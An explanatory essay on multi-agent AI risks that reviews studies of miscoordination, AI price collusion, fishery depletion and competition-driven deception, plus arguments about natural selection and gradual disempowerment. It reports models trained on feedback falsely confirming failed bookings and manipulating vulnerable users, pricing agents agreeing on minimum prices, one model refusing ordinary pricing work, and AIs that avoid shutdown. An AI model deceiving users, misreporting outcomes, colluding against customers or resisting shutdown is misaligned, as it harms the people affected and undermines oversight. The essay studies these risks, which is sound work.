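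Language models communicate easily, so Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become less common as AI systems improve. It can persist where agents have to act in a split second, or where they follow different conventions without realising it. Hammond and colleagues tested the second case in simulated driving with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One had learned to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and the other had learned to move left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the models without this training. This shows that agents that share a goal and drive competently can still fail when their conventions conflict. The experimenters built the conflict into the training, so the results don't measure how often it would occur on real roads.

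Agents that try to minimise a group's total cost can also get stuck in a bad arrangement. Suppose ten people share a server that costs 100 a month, so each pays 10. Another provider offers an equally good server for 1 a month, which any number of them could share. An agent that minimised only its own user's bill would switch. But an agent that minimised the group's total bill would stay, because if it left alone, the group would still pay 100 for the old server plus 1 for the new one. All ten agents therefore stay, although moving together would cut the total from 100 to 1.

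*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows that this is part of a wider pattern. The paper gives worst-case bounds on the "price of anarchy", which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. In cost-sharing games like the server example, and in linear congestion games, the bound gets worse as the players become more altruistic. Altruism makes no difference to the bound in one other class of games, and improves it in a simple type of congestion game. Agents also don't necessarily reach the worst equilibrium. Still, agents that share a goal need a way to coordinate their choices.

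### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures between agents by how the agents' goals relate and whether outsiders want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, as with the two relief agents. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for at least one party and worse for none. The two labs are in conflict in this sense, though neither is hostile to the other. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate when they should be competing.

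Cooperation in a payoff table can be bad for society, because the table may leave out people whom the outcome affects. Suppose the table described two sellers, with "honest" meaning a high price and "padding" meaning a discount. The loyal agents would then undercut each other, which would hurt the sellers but help their customers. Agents that learned to collude by keeping prices high would serve the sellers better while hurting customers, and there is evidence that pricing software has done this in real markets.

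More capable agents should find it easier to coordinate on a common goal. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, and Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability could make both worse. They identify seven risk factors that can contribute to miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

| Risk factor | How it can cause failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they distrust one another or make incompatible demands |
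| Network effects | A small change or error in one agent spreads to many others |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or they bind themselves to dangerous threats |
| Emergent agency | A group develops goals or abilities that no member has |
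| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine several agents or use one to compromise others |

Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent individually is not enough for safety when many agents interact. Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that what the system does is good. Under that definition, agents that cause a bad outcome are not fully aligned, but the practical problem is the same.

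Alignment researchers had already made a similar point about intent alignment, meaning that an agent tries to do what its principal wants. Even if the agent is also competent, this only covers what happens up to the moment it acts. Its impact depends on what others do at the same time, because their actions may cancel its own or interfere with them. A sufficiently advanced relief agent may be able to foresee this and plan around it, but the labs' agents already foresee everything and still have no better move. A smarter agent could tell its lab that the two labs should make a deal, if the setting allows one.

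### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the payoffs include everything that matters to each lab. If a lab would feel guilty about padding, or would lose the goodwill of colleagues, the payoffs should already reflect that. Counting these might reduce the 5 to a 2, and the agents would then no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Many real interactions are not prisoner's dilemmas, and whether a particular one is depends on facts that game theory does not provide.

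The argument also assumes that agents choose whatever best serves their goal. People often don't, and Apt and Schäfer cite many experiments in which players tend to cooperate in dilemmas where standard theory predicts they will defect. AI agents that learn from human text may sometimes do the same. But this offers only limited reassurance, because an agent that cooperates out of habit passes up gains for its principal, who may then look for an agent that defects.

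A more contested assumption is that an agent can't infer anything about the other's choice from its own. Suppose both labs use copies of the same model. Each copy might reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so honesty leads to 3 and padding to 1. If the copies match with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q for honesty and q + 5(1 − q) for padding. Honesty is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it "superrationality", and philosophers who accept it are called evidential decision theorists. Their critics reply that choosing honesty doesn't cause the other copy to be honest, and that padding gains more whatever the other copy does. Identical reasoning would help the two labs, although it hurt the relief agents, who needed to make different choices.

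Finally, the argument assumes that the agents meet once, that no one will reward or punish them afterwards, and that they cannot make a binding agreement. These conditions are the easiest to change.

### Repetition, reputation and binding agreements

Suppose the labs book time every week, and after each week they share the cluster for another week with probability d. Each agent is honest until the other pads, and then pads every week after that. An agent that pads first gains 2 that week but loses 2 in every later week. The expected number of later weeks is d / (1 − d), so honesty is an equilibrium when d is at least 1/2. In that equilibrium, the agents are as loyal to their labs as before, but they cooperate because padding would not benefit their labs.

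Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because padding every week is also an equilibrium. If both agents know which week is the last, they have no reason to be honest that week, so they have no reason to be honest the week before, and so on back to the first week. One request that looks padded, even by mistake, can also end cooperation permanently. The best-known alternative is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Baumann notes that more forgiving versions can stop a single defection from setting off a cycle of retaliation.

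Reputation can also support cooperation when the same two agents rarely meet. Other labs may refuse to share with an agent that is known to pad. According to Baumann, this only works if reputations are accurate enough and enough people know about them. That is difficult with AI agents, because their owners can operate them from anywhere and easily delete or replace them. Social norms can help too, but someone has to take on the burden of enforcing them, and everyone would prefer that someone else did it.

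A binding agreement can solve even a one-off dilemma. If the labs agree to a fine of more than 2 for padding, honesty becomes each agent's best choice whatever the other does. The agreement has to bind both sides, because if lab A alone promised to be honest, lab B's agent would pad and get 5. Agreements can also include payments. Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coastal road worth 2. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coastal road. Each car's best choice is the motorway, so each gets 3. If one took the coastal road and the other's passenger paid 2 in compensation, both would get 4.

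Such deals can fail when the parties hide how much they value them. A passenger who would accept 2 may demand more, and the other may refuse. Hammond and colleagues point out that greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem, because the agents have strategic reasons to keep the information private. Software agents might have an advantage over people because they could in theory read each other's code and cooperate only with programs that would do the same. This idea had no practical applications yet when Hammond and colleagues were writing in 2025.

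In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field devoted to these problems, with the aim of helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They group the abilities this requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The relief agents lack communication, while the labs' agents understand each other perfectly but need a commitment or an institution. At the time, much work on multi-agent systems concerned agents with a common goal, and Dafoe and colleagues called for more research on agents with mixed motives, where trust and deception matter.

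One example is a car trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the car commits to moving on rather than staying in the gap. Rules for whole populations of agents, such as congestion charges, are part of the same programme, and a later section covers their design.

Dafoe and colleagues also warn that the skills agents use to cooperate can also cause harm. A group that cooperates well can exclude outsiders, and an agent that can make believable promises can often make believable threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which is more effective when victims can trust the attacker to restore their files after they pay.

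## How competition rewards less aligned behaviour

The two labs' agents stayed the same throughout, but competition can also change agents. A company may train its agent further on whatever wins customers, until it no longer behaves like the agent its developer tested. Even without retraining, business may move to the agents that win most often, so that they handle more of the market. In both cases, the winning behaviour spreads. Whether that behaviour is aligned depends largely on what the people choosing the agents can see.

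### Training on what wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience. Anyone can download and retrain these models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to an ancient god who demanded child sacrifice. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), traced the name to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, by way of blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about races to the bottom.

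The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were instructed to be persuasive but also to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 personas from a collection of character sketches that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages about the same item, wrote down its thoughts and had to choose one.

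El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two drafts, the audience votes, and the model learns to reproduce the winning draft along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback adds a second exercise, in which the model learns to predict what each persona thought. The quantity to minimise, averaged over all items, is

−log π(w | a) − λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

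Here, a is the item, m₁ and m₂ are the drafts, w is the winning draft with its reasoning, and tᵢ is persona i's comment. El and Zou set λ to 1. Setting it to 0 would give rejection fine-tuning.

Both methods worked, at least a little, in every task. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of their contests against the untrained ones. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then checked the test messages for harmful content.

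| Messages with harmful content | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
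| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Of the 20 rates for trained models, 18 are higher than the same model's rate before training. The two exceptions are Llama's rates of social media disinformation, which fell while its posts became more popular.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Text feedback raised Qwen's social media disinformation by 188.6%, from 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The abstract's "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. That rise comes entirely from one of the three times GPT-4o ran the check. In the other two, Llama scored 2.54% both before and after this training.

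The abstract also pairs figures from different training runs. For sales, it puts a 6.3% increase beside the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase comes from Llama under rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract puts a 4.9% gain in vote share, from Llama under text feedback, beside increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, from Qwen under rejection fine-tuning. That Qwen run gained 2.4% in vote share. Only the social media figures come from a single run. The same pairings appear in the October 2025 version and in the abstract that El and Zou have listed at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference.

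These gains are also percentage points above an even split. The "6.3% increase in sales" means the trained Llama won 56.3% of contests against the untrained one. Total sales could not rise, because every shopper had to buy one of the two products.

The results only partly support the suggestion in the word "bargain" that the models gave up honesty to get success. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales hardly moved. Llama's posts did better while containing less disinformation. Even where success and harm rose together, harm can explain only a small part of the gain, unless GPT-4o failed to flag a great deal of it. If every additional misleading pitch from Llama had turned an even contest into a certain win, those pitches would account for 0.16 of the 5.93 points that Llama gained with text feedback. For Qwen's posts, the same calculation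 gives at most 1.6 of 7.5 points.

One plausible explanation is that audiences like vivid, specific writing, and a model that writes more specifically also invents more details. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case doesn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentions "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it specifies silicone, which isn't in the product description. If so, a seller could remove invented details before publishing and keep most of the benefit, which would make the misrepresentation more like carelessness than something needed to win.

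The checks were fairly crude. The disinformation check tested only for numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source. It caught a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78, but it would have missed any falsehood without a number. The populism check tested for phrases such as "take back", which can be divisive without being dishonest. El and Zou compared 100 of GPT-4o's labels with human judgments. Agreement was good on most checks and weakest on unsafe encouragement. But they used only ten negative examples for each check, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as the rates of 1% or 2% that some checks measured.

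The later version of the paper adds two tests. In the first, El and Zou replaced the 20 characters with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77.4% with text feedback but fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning.

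The other test used real people, who compared sales pitches from Llama before and after text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical analysis overstates the certainty of this result because it treated the choices as independent, though they came from 38 people who each judged about 25 pairs. The experiment also measured only persuasion, not whether people would still have preferred the trained model's pitch if they had known which claims were false.

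### Competition or approval

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but they ran no control without a rival message. In training, the rival message was another draft by the same model. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI also had contractors compare several drafts by one model, a process not usually described as market competition. The main difference is that the contractors followed guidelines about what makes a good answer, while El and Zou's personas said what they would buy, like or vote for.

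Training a model to win users' approval can cause similar harm even without a competitor. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had gone through, because users who heard about the error gave it bad ratings. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

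When only 2% of the users were open to this kind of manipulation, the assistant learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Continued safety training improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn to behave this way without competing against a rival. It doesn't show how often real users would reward bad behaviour, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward it.

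Competition may still matter because it affects what a company trains its assistant to do and whether the company can afford to stop that training. A company with no competitors could accept lower ratings while it fixed the false booking confirmations, but a company whose customers can leave for a more agreeable assistant would find this harder. An experiment could separate the effect of competition from that of training on ratings by training one copy of a model on ratings of single messages and another on head-to-head contests, with the same audience and the same amount of training. If the second copy became more deceptive than the first, competition itself would be adding to the deception.

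*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates something closer to a market, in which two agents bid for a contract. Each agent has a private profile of what it can do, and a client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the agents say. After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions once, without any retraining of the underlying model.

All six models became more deceptive after this revision, even when their instructions didn't mention deception. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, and GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%. Before any revision, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so competition increased deception that was already common.

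Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour honest strategies when revising their instructions. One of these, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, won every contest in the main test. But honest strategies carried over less well to new kinds of contract. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won 67% of contests after honesty-guided revision and 100% after deception-guided revision. Even when guided towards honesty, Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five deceptive claims per session by the study's own count. The client never learned whether the winner could do the work, and the simulation left out long-term reputation, which usually makes it harder for a contractor that overpromises to win its next contract.

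Training that rewards an agent for favouring a business doesn't always make it lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents on cases where company policy entitled the customer to something, such as a refund. Each model first answered a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed, so that ignorance would not count as lying. It then dealt with the customer under private pressure to save the company money. When models were trained on the same cases, none of the rewards that favoured the business caused a statistically significant increase in lying, while training for honesty significantly reduced it.

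None of these studies repeats El and Zou's experiment, and each measures a different kind of dishonesty. Together they make it credible that training for approval can produce deception, but they don't establish that competition always produces it or how large the effect would be with real customers. They also show that developers can counteract deception by training for honesty.

### Selection without any training

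An agent can become common without changing at all. Suppose that many gyms use AI assistants to handle cancellations, and 1% of them use a version that avoids mentioning the customer's right to cancel. These gyms keep more members, so they open new branches and other gyms copy their software. In each round, the number of evasive assistants grows 5% faster than the number of honest ones. If p₀ is the evasive version's starting share, its share after n rounds is

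p(n) = p₀ · 1.05ⁿ / (p₀ · 1.05ⁿ + 1 − p₀)

The ratio of evasive to honest assistants starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. It reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds. If a round is a month, the evasive version goes from 1% to half of all gyms in just under eight years. If a round is a week, this takes less than two years. Another 94 rounds would bring its share to 99%.

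Even a small advantage lets the evasive version spread if the advantage lasts. Starting from 1% of the population, the evasive version takes about 462 rounds to reach half with a 1% advantage, and about 25 with a 20% advantage. With a 5% advantage, a version that began as one assistant in a million would take about 283 rounds, only three times as long as one that began at 1%. Testing every new assistant and removing nearly all the evasive ones therefore delays the spread but doesn't stop it.

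Removing a small fraction of the evasive assistants every round after deployment can stop them from spreading, as long as the removals continue. If customers, courts or the developer withdraw a fraction c of them each round, their relative growth factor becomes 1.05 × (1 − c), which is less than 1 when c is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. With a withdrawal rate of 10%, the evasive version would shrink from half the population to 1% in about 81 rounds.

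The advantage may also shrink as the evasive version spreads. Evasion works best on customers who trust what an assistant tells them, and if many gyms used it, customers would start to check their contracts. If the advantage fell steadily from 5% to zero by the time 30% of gyms were evasive, the evasive share would level off near 30%. That would be bad for customers, but most gyms would still not use the evasive version.

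The formula applies equally to an honest assistant that grows 5% faster because customers recommend it to their friends. Selection favours whatever has the advantage, and we can't work out what that is from the formula alone.

### The argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that selfish AI systems will often have the advantage. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Evolution by natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how successfully variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers produce many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly. New versions can also appear much faster than biological generations.

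Hendrycks then argues that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will give more work and freedom to whichever systems perform best. A system that can deceive, gather resources or avoid being shut down may outperform one that can't. He thinks the mechanisms usually used to explain how altruism evolves would do little to protect people. Animals help their relatives, as well as partners who can return the favour, but AI systems are more closely related to one another than to us, and people may one day have little to offer them in return.

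The comparison with nature overlooks that people do the selecting. Wolves became dogs because people kept the ones they could live with. Companies that buy AI agents want them to be reliable, and an agent that deceives outsiders may well deceive its owner. A developer whose agents misbehave can lose customers, face bad press and be ordered to pay damages, while one known for trustworthy systems can charge more for them. On this view, competition is one of the main reasons to expect aligned systems to win, and safety training helps make a product worth buying.

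This objection is right about traits that buyers can observe and care about. A hospital that found its scheduling agent inventing appointments would replace it quickly. The objection is weaker when the harm is hidden, as with the false booking confirmations, or appears only after the contract ends. It is weakest when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, as with the gym that is satisfied with its evasive assistant. Hendrycks's argument therefore establishes that selection will act on AI systems, but whether selection favours alignment will depend on the trait and the market.

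Suppliers can also restrict what their customers train models to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job, but it allowed the sales and social media tasks. The restriction had limited effect, because El and Zou had already done the same training on Qwen and Llama using their university's computers. A single run took one or two hours on one graphics processor.

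### Failure across a whole economy

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes how competition between many AI systems could end in disaster without any single system taking over. In its main story, companies automate their management and engineering. Companies that wait for human approval are slower than those that don't, so they either stop waiting or lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and become very productive, but nobody can understand or redirect the network they form, and it eventually uses up resources that people need to survive.

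Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning its result doesn't depend on which agents carry it out. If one company refused to automate, another would take its place. Making one company's system more loyal to its owners would not change the result either, just as repairing one lab's agent did not end the padding. Researchers who align one system at a time could miss the problem, because it can occur without any system malfunctioning.

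Liability is one reason to doubt Critch's story. A company that poisons a river can be sued, and its insurer will want to know what its systems are doing. The owners also need clean water themselves, and they would have capable AI advisers who could warn them where the process was heading. The story requires all of them to fail to act on a threat to their own lives.

The advice would not be enough by itself, because an owner who slowed down alone would lose business without saving the river. But the warnings could lead owners and voters to support a rule that binds every company. Liability is also weak when thousands of companies each cause a small part of the damage, because a court needs a defendant whose contribution it can identify. The story is therefore most convincing for harm that is widely shared, slow and hard to trace, and much less convincing for an accident at one factory. It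 is hypothetical, and Critch gives no measured rates from which to calculate how likely it is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even when their formal rights are weak. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs.

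Competition speeds up the process, because a company or country that kept people in roles that AI could fill more cheaply would fall behind. Losses of influence could also reinforce one another. Companies with more economic power could use it to shape laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to regain influence through politics. States that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since a government that doesn't depend on taxes has less need to bargain with its citizens. All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its principal.

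However, people would still own things and could still vote. A retired person does no paid work, but companies compete for the pension she spends and politicians compete for her vote. If people owned shares in the automated companies, or governments taxed those companies and distributed the money, customers could keep rewarding products that served them. AI assistants loyal to ordinary users could also help them compare products, detect manipulation and organise politically, which many people now lack the time to do.

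Much depends on whether people can keep their ownership and voting rights after they lose their economic leverage. Pensioners keep theirs today, but they live among workers whose labour the state still needs, so they are only partial evidence. Oil states don't settle the question either. Norway has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, because customers and voters are better able to secure legal protections while employers and governments still need them.

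### Developers under the same pressure

The companies that build AI models also compete, and this can affect their safety commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause developing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

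A developer with a six-month lead can pause for six months before anyone overtakes it, and the most capable model will not get more dangerous in that time. If its lead is one month, a rival will soon release something equally capable, and the pause will have improved safety very little. The developer will also have lost customers and income, and with them some of its influence over how the industry behaves. If only the most careful developers pause, less careful ones will build the leading models. On this reasoning, an unconditional promise to pause can make things worse.

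But the condition removes the promise when it would be most useful, because the pressure to release a model without adequate safeguards is greatest when rivals are close behind. If every leading developer adopted the same condition and they were all roughly level, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. Like the two labs, each developer would be acting reasonably given what the others were doing.

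This is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than most changes in company policy, because the new condition refers to competitors directly. But it's only one decision by one company, and Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as doubts about whether anyone could say clearly when safeguards were adequate. The new policy also requires the company to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on its models' risks, which customers and governments can use to hold it to account. A weaker promise also doesn't mean that the models became less aligned.

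If all the leading developers pledged to pause, none would face the disadvantage of pausing alone. The pledge would have to bind them all at the same time, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

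## What AI agents do in shared markets and common resources

The models in the previous section became more deceptive after they were trained to win or made to rewrite their own instructions. Researchers have also put language models into shared markets, fisheries and computer systems without further training.

### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two sellers make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If one seller makes 4 units, the other earns q × (8 − q) by making q units, which is highest when q is also 4. Competing sellers therefore make 4 units each, the price is 4, and each seller earns 16. Most buyers would have paid more than 4, and some almost 12, so buyers gain a total of 8 × 8 / 2 = 32. The sellers could instead collude and make only 3 units each.

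| | Units per seller | Price | Each seller earns | Buyers gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Colluding | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Collusion earns the two sellers a combined 4 more and costs the buyers 14. Nobody gains the other 10, which is the value of the two units the sellers no longer make. Buyers would have paid about 5 for each.

Each seller's agent serves its principal better if both collude. The sellers also face a prisoner's dilemma, since one that made 4.5 units while the other made 3 would earn 20.25. But if any such breach makes both compete in every later round, the seller that cheats gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in each of those later rounds. Collusion is then an equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least 53%. Repetition can keep prices high in the same way that it could stop the two labs' agents from padding their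 requests. Agents that cooperate, and so serve their sellers better, can therefore make the collective outcome worse.

### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without being told to. Two sellers each had a GPT-4 agent that set a price in each of 300 rounds. The sellers' products differed slightly, so a seller that charged a little more lost only some of its customers. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not send messages, and nobody told them that the rival was an AI. Each agent wrote down plans and insights, which it received in the next round.

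Fish and colleagues instructed all the agents to make long-run profit their top priority, but wrote two versions of the next few lines. In the "profit prompt", they told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the "sales prompt", they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion. They ran each version 21 times.

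Each unit cost 1 to make. In the competitive equilibrium of a single round, both sellers would charge 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. With the sales prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above 1.92, and the sellers' profits came close to a monopolist's. Under the study's demand formula, sellers sell about 22% fewer units at the monopoly price than at the competitive price.

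The sales prompt gave the agents no new information. When asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on, so a seller could raise prices with a harmless-looking edit. A third prompt said that early profit is better than late profit, which in theory makes collusion harder to sustain. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 under the sales prompt, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

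To test whether worries about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. The worry therefore partly explains the agents' prices, although the effect is small and the procedure also erased the agent's insights.

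Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues define it broadly, as any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without a human designing that result. A narrower definition requires sellers to keep prices high because undercutting would bring punishment, and the evidence for this is weaker. With the profit prompt, agents responded to a rival's price cut of 0.10 by cutting their own price by about 0.01 on average in the next round. Because agents' prices tended to persist, a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the rival's price by about 0.02. If both sellers started at 1.80, the demand formula implies that this cut would raise the profit of the seller who made it from about 32.7 to 34.5 per round. These figures are averages, and the agents may have reacted more sharply to large cuts.

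When one seller used the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, the agent with the sales prompt charged less and earned more. This is further evidence that some of the high prices may have come from agents that missed a chance to profit by charging less, rather than from stable collusion, though buyers pay the same in either case.

Fish and colleagues didn't first test whether the agents were aligned. GPT-4 had gone through RLHF, and when asked, it replied that it would not help sellers collude, which it called illegal and unethical. A cautious seller could rely on that answer and still charge well above the competitive price. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 made the opposite mistake in preliminary trials with a single seller, where it refused to continue in two of three runs because its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

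It is also unclear whether the pricing agents failed their principals. They served sellers who care only about profit well, but sellers who want to avoid trouble with competition authorities may be less satisfied. Even so, liability under US law generally depends on an agreement between competitors, and these agents never made one.

### Newer models and larger markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the profit prompt.

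| | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-5.2's median price, 1.72, was about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, and its average price was about 70% of the way to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues describe its prices as about halfway, which is true only of the median. Two years of progress in language models had not removed the tendency to price above the competitive level. A 2025 follow-up by the same team also found this tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

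Fish and colleagues saw something similar in auctions where two bidders placed the same value on an item. In theory, competition should push both bids up to that value and leave no profit. Agents that were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents that were reminded that higher bids win more often.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

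The agreements on minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with equal costs and identical products may also charge the same price. How far the price was above cost matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report this, the number of runs, or any alignment test before the game.

Agents can also collude by dividing up products. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly. The paper uses that experiment as the starting point for a market with enforced rules, which a later section covers.

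Some companies already use generative AI for pricing, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. The experiments show that a model's willingness to condemn collusion is poor evidence of how it will set prices. They don't show that these companies' customers are paying collusive prices, because real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers who shop elsewhere, and people may review the software's recommendations.

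### Sharing a fishery

Sellers who hold back output in a market harm their customers, but holding back in a fishery can benefit everyone who fishes there. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

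Starting with a full lake, the agents can each catch 10 tons a month and finish the year with 120 tons. If they each take 12 tons a month, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow back to 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. The agents take the last fish in the third month, and each ends up with 32 tons.

Piatti and colleagues also built versions with sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, where the resource shrinks and recovers in the same way. They ran each model five times in each version, or 15 times in all. All five agents in a run used the same model.

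| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo differ by only two runs out of 15, so the order of the best models means little. They differ much more clearly from the weakest models, whose agents typically exhausted the resource almost at once and got about 20 units each.

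An agent that helps empty the lake in the first month gets its own principal 20 tons when it could have had 120. Many of these agents therefore failed to foresee the results of their choices, rather than being loyal agents caught in a social dilemma. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. The models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer.

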